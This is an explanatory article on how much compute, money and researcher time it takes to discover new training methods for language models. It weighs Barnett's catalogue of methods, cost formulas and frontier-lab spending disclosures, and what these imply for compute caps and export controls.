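# What It Costs to Discover New Training Methods in Machine Learning

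## What it takes to find a training method, and how the cost is counted

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples. A training method is any reusable change to how people build or train such a program that improves its performance or lets it reach the same performance with less computing. Finding these methods takes computer chips, money and the time of skilled people, and researchers disagree about how much of each is needed. Some think a small team with a few machines can find most of the important methods. Others think discovery needs computing on the scale of the largest AI companies, and still others think good researchers are scarcer than chips. They disagree partly because the cost of a method varies enormously depending on what is counted.

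### Training a language model

Most recent work on training methods concerns large language models, the programs behind chat assistants and coding agents. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers feed the model text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and have it predict each next token. The loss measures how bad these predictions are, and it is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that really came next. After each batch of text, software calculates how every parameter contributed to the loss and adjusts it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers compare versions of a model by their validation loss, which is the loss on text the model never trains on.

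Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text, and post-training turns it into one that answers questions, writes code and declines some requests. Post-training usually combines fine-tuning on worked examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for a current model, Beam, which has 501.3 billion parameters, about 23.4 billion of them active for any one token. Pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took a little under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, the chips that do nearly all the arithmetic. The main reinforcement-learning run then took four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs.

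A training method can alter any part of this. The best-known change of architecture, the layout of the network itself, is the Transformer, which a group at Google published in 2017. Earlier networks for text processed a passage one token at a time. The Transformer compares every token with every other in a fixed number of sequential steps, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations at once. The drawback, as Sanderson, Foley and colleagues explain in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), is that the work grows with the square of the length of the text.

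An optimiser is the rule that converts the loss into changes to the parameters. Many developers also shrink all parameters slightly at every step to stop them growing too large. The optimiser AdamW (2017) applies this shrinkage separately from the changes based on the loss. Meta used this small modification to train Llama 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train V3.

Data recipes determine what a model is trained on. Reflection AI sorted its web pages by subject before filtering them, because the standard quality filters would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens in its mathematics, code and science collections. A writer at the research group Epoch AI suspects that better data explains more of the recent progress than better algorithms do, and so considers the usual term "algorithmic progress" a misnomer.

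Developers use scaling rules to decide how to divide a bigger budget between a larger model and more text. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, both grow in equal proportion. An earlier rule put less into text, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the error partly to the small size of the models used to derive it.

Finally, some methods spread the work over many chips. In the simplest arrangement, every chip keeps its own copy of the model and the optimiser's state. ZeRO (2019) divides these among the chips, so a much larger model fits into the same memory.

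### Operations and capacity

The word "compute" can mean two things. Strictly, it means the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, that a piece of work uses. It can also mean hardware capacity, which is the number of these operations the available chips can perform per second. Slow chips can still perform a large total number of operations if they run for long enough.

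*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates the total compute and the hardware capacity used to develop each of 36 methods. It puts the experiments in the Transformer paper at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Google group ran them on a single machine with eight P100 chips, which together could perform about 85 trillion operations per second. At full rated speed, that machine would need five and a half days. One chip could do the same work in about six weeks.

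ZeRO, by contrast, took a negligible number of operations to develop, but its developers had hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations per second, almost 600 times the capacity behind the Transformer. ZeRO doesn't change the result of the arithmetic, so there is no need to train a model to the end to check that it is as good as before. A few training steps show whether the model fits in memory and how fast it runs. But those steps have to test the traffic between chips, which can only be observed when many chips are working together. Unlike with the Transformer, running fewer chips for longer would not be enough.

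Large connected blocks of chips also have their own market. In December 2026 Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX was seeing rents rise for large blocks with fast networking and fall for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. This is weak evidence about prices, because Musk gave no percentages and was looking for chips to rent at the time.

### Measuring what a method is worth

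Researchers compare methods as different as a filter for web pages and a new optimiser by converting the benefit of each into the compute it saves. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Raw accuracy scores would have been a poor measure of progress, because a rise from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent is much harder to achieve than one from 89 to 94, though both are gains of five points.

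Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) gave the idea its current name, compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. A gain of 2 means reaching the same loss with half the compute (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). In the Transformer paper's comparison, the best earlier English-to-German translation system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The basic Transformer beat its score with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a gain of at least 23.

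Two training runs rarely end at the same loss, so researchers fit a curve to estimate how much compute the baseline, or existing recipe, would need to match a new method. Reflection AI trained its baseline at several sizes and fitted the formula L(C) = a × C^b + c, where C is compute, L is the loss and c is the level below which the loss will not fall. In an invented example, a = 1, b = −½ and c = 2, and compute is counted in units of 10²⁰ FLOP. (Real curves fall much more slowly, but the square root keeps the arithmetic easy.) With four units, the baseline reaches a loss of 2 + 1/√4, or 2.5, and a new method reaches 2.4. The baseline would need 6.25 units to reach 2.4, since 1/√6.25 is 0.4, so the compute-equivalent gain is 6.25 ÷ 4, or about 1.56. A developer who keeps using four units with the new method has an "effective compute" of 6.25 units.

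The size of a measured gain depends on how it is measured. Hernandez and Brown point out that AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements separately and multiplied the results to get a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all of them gained only 7.9-fold. Some gains also change with the size of the training run.

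### From idea to final training run

Coming up with an idea takes little compute. Someone notices a fault, works out a remedy on paper and writes the code. In Beam, the router, which sends each token to a subset of the parameters, tended to become unstable late in training. The engineers suspected that a correction of constant size did harm once the routing had settled, so they made it shrink to zero by the end of training. The remedy is one line of algebra, but thinking of it took researcher hours, which hardly anybody records, and an unpredictable amount of calendar time.

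The next step is to run small experiments. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard test for new architectures with five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The smallest version of the test trains one model at each budget. It uses 1.44 × 10²⁰ FLOP in all, over two thirds of it in the largest run. This version uses the old architecture's settings, such as how far the parameters move at each step, which may not suit the new one. The thorough version tries four to six model sizes at every budget and, in the paper's example, sixteen combinations of settings for each size, which multiplies the compute by 64 to 96. A researcher with a good feel for the right settings can skip much of this search, so skill can reduce the compute needed.

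The next step is ablation, which means removing or changing one component to see how much it contributes. Reflection AI requires an ablation for every change to its pretraining recipe. Its engineers run them on models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and found little useful signal below 500 million. They keep the amount of text per parameter constant, so compute rises roughly with the square of model size. At that rate, a run at 500 million parameters takes about 1/2,200 of the compute of Beam's pretraining run, and one at 6 billion takes about 1/15.

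The engineers count a difference as real only above 5 per cent, since chance alone produces smaller ones. They would therefore dismiss each of two dozen 3 per cent gains, even though together these would double a model's efficiency if they simply multiplied. This stage requires many medium-sized runs and people to interpret them. Chips matter more than calendar time, because different ablations can run in parallel.

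Tests at larger scale come next. Reflection AI occasionally bundles many proposals and trains the next-largest model with all of them, which reveals overlaps that single ablations miss. If the result matches the forecast, the bundle becomes the new baseline. Wang and colleagues have their contributors train a one-billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens, or roughly 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP by their rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. They compare models only after a run finishes, because the ranking can reverse as the learning rate falls near the end. Runs at this stage are few and long, and adding researchers does little to shorten them.

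The last step is to use the method in a final training run. Beam's pretraining used up to about 4.1 million chip-hours, with thousands of chips working together for weeks. The recipe has to be right by then, which is the purpose of the earlier work.

### Putting a price on it

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money with this formula:

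cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's rated speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful arithmetic, and it is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. Beam's engineers measured 21 per cent on newer chips.

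At 30 per cent of its peak speed, one chip does 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 3,600, or about 1.07 × 10¹⁸, useful operations in an hour. The 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for the Transformer paper therefore take about 37 chip-hours, which cost $75 at $2 an hour.

Two dollars an hour is on the low side at present. The H100, which has the same rated speed as the H800, was priced at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The median advertised rate for November was higher, at $3.92, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). At these prices, the Transformer experiments cost $110 and $147. Even at the higher price and a utilisation of 0.15, the total is under $300. At $2 an hour, the cheapest version of Wang and colleagues' small-scale test costs about $270, and the thorough version costs between $17,000 and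 $26,000.

The $75 is the cost of repeating the published runs on a modern chip. It is not what Google paid in 2017 for slower hardware, and it excludes labor. The paper had eight authors, and $75 would not have paid them all for an hour. The total depends on which other costs are included, and there are four common ways to choose them.

The narrowest count includes only the runs whose results appear in the publication. It is the easiest figure to estimate from outside, and the one Barnett's catalogue gives.

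A broader count covers the whole project, including failed trials, preliminary runs, debugging and salaries. Outsiders can seldom see these. Wang and colleagues complain that public reports on new models rarely record which ideas the developers abandoned, or why. Denain and Wu say that chips also do less useful work per hour in this phase, because jobs crash and chips sit idle between runs, so a utilisation figure of 30 per cent is probably too high. Barnett therefore treats the reported figure as a lower bound on the compute a team used, but not on the compute the method *required*, since a more efficient team might have needed less.

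One can also count the research that a method builds on. The Transformer used byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting words into common fragments, and Barnett estimates that the experiments behind that encoding took about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The Transformer also took the idea of attention from earlier translation systems. This way of counting has no natural stopping point, and because many later methods build on the same earlier work, counting all of that work toward each method would count it repeatedly.

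The remaining boundary also includes the testing at scale that comes before adoption, which is often done by someone other than the inventor. Fill-in-the-middle training teaches a model to supply a missing passage from the text on either side of it. The 2022 paper that introduced it to large language models used about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. When DeepSeek considered the method in 2024, its own trials used about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than the original research, at a cost of about $160,000 by the formula above. Other developers who want the method must either trust those results or pay for their own tests.

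## The view that most methods are found with modest resources

The published experiments behind the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Repeating them all would cost about $2.8 million, assuming 30 per cent utilisation and $2 a chip-hour. It would take about half as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's final training run for V3, which used 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, according to Josephson. Eleven of the methods account for 98 per cent of the cost. Repeating the experiments for the other 25, which include the Transformer, would cost about $54,000 in total.

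On this view, the ideas behind leading models came mostly from experiments that many start-ups and some university groups could afford, even though training the models themselves is expensive. If this is right, limits on chips would do little to slow the discovery of new methods, and a company or country with few chips could keep up in research even if it could not build the largest models.

### How Barnett chose and costed the methods

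Barnett presented the study in July 2025 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Barnett uses the phrase "some initial work" on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's page about the study. No earlier study had measured the compute behind methods in actual use.

Barnett wanted methods that developers had used in their models, which are not always the ones researchers cite most. The search started with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the strongest open models at release and whose developers described the training in detail. Llama 3 builds on two earlier Llama models and V3 on DeepSeek-V2, so the search covered five models. A method qualified if the developers of any of the five used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they changed.

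For each method, Barnett calculated the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including ablations, and added up the results. Some researchers supplied figures by correspondence. Many papers don't give enough detail about the chips used, so Barnett has a hardware figure for only 23 of the 36 methods.

The table lists six of the entries. Hardware is measured in H100 chips, each capable of about 1,000 trillion operations per second, and the experiments are priced at $2 per chip-hour.

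| Method | What it does | FLOP | Hardware in H100s | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (2017) | Shrinks parameters separately from the loss-based changes | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 | $33 |
| Transformer (2017) | Compares all tokens with one another in parallel | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 | $75 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides the model and optimiser state among chips | Negligible | 50 | Negligible |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the comparison of tokens | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | $1,200 |
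| Chinchilla rule (2022) | Divides a budget between model size and text | 1.05 × 10²³ | Unknown | $197,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown | $720,000 |

FlashAttention is a good example of the methods this view describes. It makes Transformers faster by moving less data between a chip's small, fast memory and its large, slow memory, and it doesn't change the result of the computation. An academic group in the United States developed it on hardware equivalent to two or three of today's standard chips, and Meta used it for Llama 3.

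### How many methods were cheap

Nine of the 36 methods used negligible compute. Eight of these, including ZeRO, reorganise a calculation without changing its result, and the ninth, SentencePiece, is a program for splitting text into tokens. In total, 21 methods used less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The median for all 36 is about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or $2,200. Barnett concludes that about half of the methods used less compute than training GPT-2 did, and that about half needed no more than eight H100s can provide.

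The half of the methods under the limit on operations is not the same as the half under the limit on hardware. ZeRO is well under the first limit but over the second. So is PTD-P, a 2021 method of splitting a model across chips along three dimensions at once. Its developers used few operations but had the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Only 13 of the 36 methods definitely fit under both limits.

The hardware result also lacks figures for nine of the eleven methods that took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Eight H100s would need most of a year to repeat the smallest of the nine, so few of them can have been found on a machine of that size. If none were, then between 14 and 18 of the 36 methods fall under the eight-H100 threshold. Barnett's "about half" is the top of that range.

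Cheap experiments also don't imply independent inventors. Companies developed 29 of the 36 methods, and academic groups seven.

### Rising requirements

Among methods that took a measurable amount of compute, the FLOP used to find each new one grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of a typical method nearly doubled annually.

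Barnett extends both trends to 2028 and gets a median of 10²⁴ FLOP per method and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. At 1.07 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per chip-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 936,000 chip-hours, or 39 days on 1,000 H100s. That costs $1.9 million at $2 per chip-hour, and between $2.8 million and $3.7 million at the rental prices of November 2026. This would be a small expense for a leading lab, since the projected compute and hardware are still 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the frontier models of 2025, but most university groups could not afford it.

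The projection is uncertain, because three years of growth multiplies requirements by 6 at the bottom of the confidence interval and by 39 at the top. But the newest methods in the catalogue already show the same trend. All eight methods from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2's training run. Their median is about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or $230,000, a hundred times the median for the whole catalogue. Most of the cheap methods are old, so the figure for "half of all methods" reflects a decade in which nearly everybody had smaller computers.

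Supporters of the view can answer that researchers use the chips they have. The FLOP used to develop a method correlates with the hardware its developers had, and Barnett thinks the growth in chips explains at least part of the growth in FLOP. A team with a thousand chips will run more baselines and train larger models than a team with eight, whether or not the method requires it. DeepSeek's work from 2024 offers some support for this. Its technique for spreading tokens evenly across the parts of a model took 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about $5,200 of compute. Its multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the record a model keeps of earlier tokens, took 56 times as much. This one case doesn't settle whether multi-head latent attention could have been developed with as little compute, but it shows that researchers were still finding methods with modest resources in 2024.

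### Caps and export controls

Barnett is interested in this because several proposals for governing AI depend on limiting compute, and these limits become less effective if people keep finding ways to do more with less compute. Barnett considers two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap would limit the operations an organisation may perform in a period, for example to 10²¹ a month. A hardware cap would limit the chips it may own or use, for example to a total of 5,000 trillion operations per second, the capacity of five H100s or 16 older A100s.

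Under the example monthly allowance, 18 of the 36 methods in the catalogue would have fit within one month's compute and 25 within a year's. The other eleven would have taken between five and a half and 32 years. The gap arises because no method in the catalogue falls between 1.01 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Barnett infers that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods dramatically, since even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would have blocked only about half of the methods studied. If anything, this overstates the effect, because people under a cap could use their allowance more carefully or run their chips for longer. Caps at the levels projected for 2028 might do more. Barnett, who would accept slower AI progress in exchange for safety, finds his main finding unwelcome and recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal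 frameworks.

The second inference is that American export controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow research on methods in rival states, because those states already have enough hardware. DeepSeek's record fits this fairly well. Its five methods in the catalogue took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP between them, or some 500,000 chip-hours, less than a fifth of what V3's final run took. A company that can afford the final run can afford the published experiments. (The catalogue probably overstates the Chinese share of methods, though, because developers tend to cite their own work.)

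Barnett establishes that rival states have enough chips for the experiments behind any one method, but the argument is incomplete. The rate of discovery depends on how many ideas people can test at once, and a country could have enough chips to test each idea but too few to test them all at the same time. Using eight thousand chips to test ideas instead of eight may speed discovery a great deal or very little. The catalogue contains no evidence on this, since it records one successful project at a time.

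### Sutskever's argument

The best-known defender of a version of this view is Ilya Sutskever, who co-authored AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a return to research would still need tremendous amounts of compute. Sutskever replied that AlexNet took two GPUs and the Transformer took between 8 and 64 GPUs of 2017, "like, what, two GPUs of today". He added that OpenAI's o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, was not the most compute-heavy project in the world either.

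The Transformer paper used eight P100 chips, which matches the bottom of Sutskever's range. Even 64 of them would have had a combined rated speed of about 680 trillion operations per second, less than that of one H100.

Sutskever argues that demonstrating an idea takes a certain amount of compute, beyond which more may add little. In the 1990s, he says, people had good ideas but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly, so compute was the bottleneck. He thinks today's computers are large enough and that ideas have become scarce. He grants that building the very best system takes far more compute, especially when every company follows the same recipe.

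Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard gradually, because people validated it at larger and larger scale, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, with 50 ideas, would know which was the next Transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI has more compute for research than its funding suggests, because larger companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel pointed out that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total.

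This exchange weakens the view more than the history strengthens it. Sutskever offered SSI's $3 billion as evidence that the company could test its ideas properly, but that sum is over a million times the cost of the median method in Barnett's catalogue and is modest only compared with OpenAI's resources. He also has a commercial reason to think a company can beat rivals that have more compute.

### A small team's method in large models

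A recent case lets one follow a method from a small team into large models. Standard attention, the Transformer's comparison of every token with every other, becomes expensive on long texts. Linear attention replaces it with a memory of fixed size, which the model updates at each token and which therefore fills up. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined two known ways of clearing it. Their update rule is

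S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here S is the memory, k is a key (the label under which the model stores a value v), and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The number α sets how much the whole memory fades, and β sets how strongly a new value overwrites the old one under the same key. Suppose that looking up a key of length 1 returns 4, and that the new value is 10, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. Looking up the key now returns 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10, or 6.8, while values under unrelated keys fade by only a tenth. Earlier methods could do only one of these things. Mamba2 faded everything equally, and DeltaNet replaced one entry at a time but could not clear the memory quickly when the subject changed.

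The team had three members, and the first author did the work as an intern at Nvidia. Their larger test model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training it took 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost about $1,500. Training models of the same size with the two parent methods for comparison would bring the total to about $4,400.

Alibaba's Qwen team then adopted the method for a model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, this took about 350 times as much compute as the inventors' larger run. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, the team's "systematic experiments" showed that Gated DeltaNet learned from its context better than the usual alternatives, but that models with only linear attention recalled details poorly. The best results came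 from using Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and standard attention in the fourth. Qwen kept that ratio in the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet in 45 of its 60 layers, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. The design lasted through Qwen3.8, and LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes a preview of Qwen4 that keeps Gated DeltaNet and pairs it with a new form of attention.

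Moonshot, another Chinese company, also took up the method. Its *Kimi Linear* (Kimi Team, 2025) extended Gated DeltaNet so that each channel of the key fades at its own rate, instead of one number fading the whole memory. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026), by a team that included two of the original inventors, separated the decision to erase from the decision to write, which a single number had controlled in both earlier versions. Their model again had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The group was still working at the same scale as in 2024, while the requirements in Barnett's catalogue were growing 2.5-fold a year.

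The case supports the view on the point that matters most to its defenders, since the idea took modest resources to find and two large developers used it. The optimiser Muon also went from small trials to large models. But Nvidia is a large company, and Alibaba's products used a mixture whose proportions came from Alibaba's own experiments. Yang and colleagues had also tested mixtures, but they combined their method with Mamba2 or with sliding-window attention, which looks back only a fixed distance.

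### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett counts only the published runs behind successful methods, and the unpublished runs may have used more compute in total. The catalogue also omits methods that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic developed and kept private. Those companies work at the largest scale, so the missing methods may well be the ones that took a lot of compute, though outsiders can't check this.

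The study also excludes post-training. Barnett reasoned in 2025 that post-training used much less compute than pretraining, so experiments on it probably needed less compute too, but warned that this might not last. It no longer holds everywhere, since Reflection AI's main reinforcement-learning run for Beam used more chips than its pretraining did, for at least as long. A catalogue of the methods behind current models would include many for reinforcement learning, and there is no good reason to expect that those took little compute to discover.

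Counting methods also gives SentencePiece the same weight as the Transformer, though methods differ widely in how much training compute they save. Josephson estimates that multi-query attention, which mainly speeds up a finished model, saves no training compute, while the Transformer saves 10-fold to 50-fold at large scale. If the more valuable methods also took more resources to find, a simple count would make the modest-resources view look stronger than it is. The Transformer is evidence against this, since it took fewer resources than most methods in the catalogue. But Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over earlier networks grows with scale, so experiments on eight chips could not have shown how valuable it was. Barnett suggests, as future work, pairing the resources each method required with its compute-equivalent gain. Until someone does that, the catalogue shows the resources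 needed to find a typical method, but not those needed to achieve a typical gain.

Most of these omissions make the figures too low, but the figures are not minimum requirements. According to Barnett, people facing a shortage would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The gap between the quick and thorough versions of the ArchSpace test suggests that experiments could be scaled down, though with some loss of reliability.

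Barnett also expects a compute shortage to shift research toward methods that take little compute to develop and that help systems trained with little compute. A country under a tight cap might then keep finding methods as fast as before but fall behind on the ones that matter for the largest models.

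## The view that discovery needs compute on the scale of the leading labs

The opposite view is that finding better methods takes compute on the scale used by frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The main evidence for this view is how much those companies spend. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that less than a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The remaining $4.5 billion is about 1,600 times the cost of the published experiments behind all 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue.

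If this view is right, a company with few chips can't make up the difference with good ideas, and export controls would slow a country's research as well as its training runs.

### Why testing gets expensive at the frontier

A company training the largest model so far has nobody to copy. Denain and Wu argue that it must spend heavily on experiments to learn which of the many promising changes to the recipe work at that size. Experiments on small models use less compute but are an imperfect guide, and the more a method's value depends on scale, the closer to full size the company has to test it. Each of the largest ablations for Reflection AI's Beam used about a fifteenth as much compute as Beam's pretraining run. A company that tested 100 ideas once each at that relative size would use almost seven times as much compute on those tests as on the final pretraining run.

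A better method can make training cheaper even while research gets more expensive. OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example, described in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Researchers then found reinforcement-learning methods that teach a model to reason at length before it answers, which made extra post-training compute far more useful. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer could match an older model while cutting pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and keeping post-training spending at $2 million. GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's spending on development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

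Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, experiment compute and training data. Trials on a larger model take more compute because in reinforcement learning the model has to attempt each task, and OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models had been better at coding. This is an outsider's inference that OpenAI has not confirmed. If it is correct, OpenAI had the resources for a larger final run but not for the experiments to prepare for it.

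Supporters also point to where the major methods came from. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists, among others, modern language models based on the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, all of which OpenAI and Google developed. The essay's writer concedes in a note that these ideas may not have needed much compute. The Transformer supports that concession, because it was trained on only eight chips, though at one of the world's richest companies.

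### How OpenAI's $5 billion breaks down

Epoch AI took the totals in its estimate from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for customers, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years. Amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so a $1 billion charge in one year implies that OpenAI spent more than that. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years and counted $2 billion. That brings total compute spending to $6.8 billion, and development compute (training plus research) to $5 billion.

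The guess about amortisation doesn't change the result much. Spreading the cost over four years would make development compute $7 billion and the share spent on final runs about 7 per cent. Taking the $1 billion at face value would make that share 12 per cent.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025, since developers pay for training some months before release. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. There was better evidence about its chips than about its FLOP, so Epoch AI multiplied ranges for the number of H100s (40,000 to 100,000), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price of a chip-hour ($1.50 to $3). The geometric means of these ranges give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and converted it to dollars. GPT-4o, at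 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have cost between $19 million and $94 million at 30 per cent utilisation and $2 a chip-hour.

The final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6 per cent of development compute. The inputs are uncertain, and the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of the year, but the conclusion that final runs took a minority of the money is robust. Even at the top of all three ranges at once, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24 per cent of the $5 billion.

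### Two Chinese companies open their books

One year at one company might be unusual. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on development compute in their listing documents. Both had published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs and compare it with the disclosed spending.

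| Company | Period | Development compute | Final runs | Everything else | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | $4.5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | $109 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | $189 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released over a period starting one quarter later. They took each model's FLOP count mostly from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the cost formula, which needs a utilisation rate and a price per chip-hour. Neither company had published those, so Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs to see how much the answer varies.

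For pretraining, most of the simulated utilisation rates fell between 15 and 35 per cent, and most prices between $1.50 and $3. If a model took 10²⁴ FLOP, a draw of 20 per cent utilisation and a $2.50 price would put the cost of the run at $3.5 million, while a draw of 30 per cent and $1.80 would put it at $1.7 million. Denain and Wu made 50,000 draws and used the spread of results as their margin of error. Within each draw they applied the same utilisation and price to every model, because a company that pays high prices for chips probably pays them for all its models. Separate draws for each model would have let the errors cancel out and made the totals look more certain than they are.

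The calculation is weakest on reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5 to 20 per cent in their main text but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. At the lower range, the same FLOP costs two to five times as much, which would raise the share taken by final runs at any company that relied heavily on reinforcement learning. The calculation overstates that share for Z.ai, whose disclosed figure covers only fees paid to outside compute providers and so somewhat understates its development compute.

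### What Anthropic has disclosed

The newest company figures come from Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American market regulator on 26 October. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.95 billion in the first six months of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). (By the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion every three months, as You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.)

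Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, of the half-year total went to development. This is what remains after subtracting the $2.38 billion cost of serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free users. The same subtraction for the first half of 2025 gives about 52 per cent. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteen-fold between the two periods, yet the share of its compute that went to customers fell.

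Anthropic's $5.93 billion figure supports the view that frontier development uses enormous amounts of compute. It can't confirm OpenAI's split between experiments and final runs, because Anthropic did not separate the two. The figure also includes Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

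### What people in the industry say about shortages

Anthropic told prospective investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", Tom's Hardware reported. The shortage it described was of chips for customers, but it also described its compute as a single resource shared across all its work, so customers and experiments compete for the same chips until new ones arrive. In April 2026, a person familiar with the company told Axios that it schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs (*AI's compute wars*, 2026).

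Tang Jie of the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, a remark Epoch AI quotes while discussing China's shortage of chips. Executives who want investors to pay for chips, or governments to let them buy more, have an interest in describing a shortage. Sutskever, who runs a company with fewer chips than its rivals, has an interest in saying that fewer chips are enough, and he has said so.

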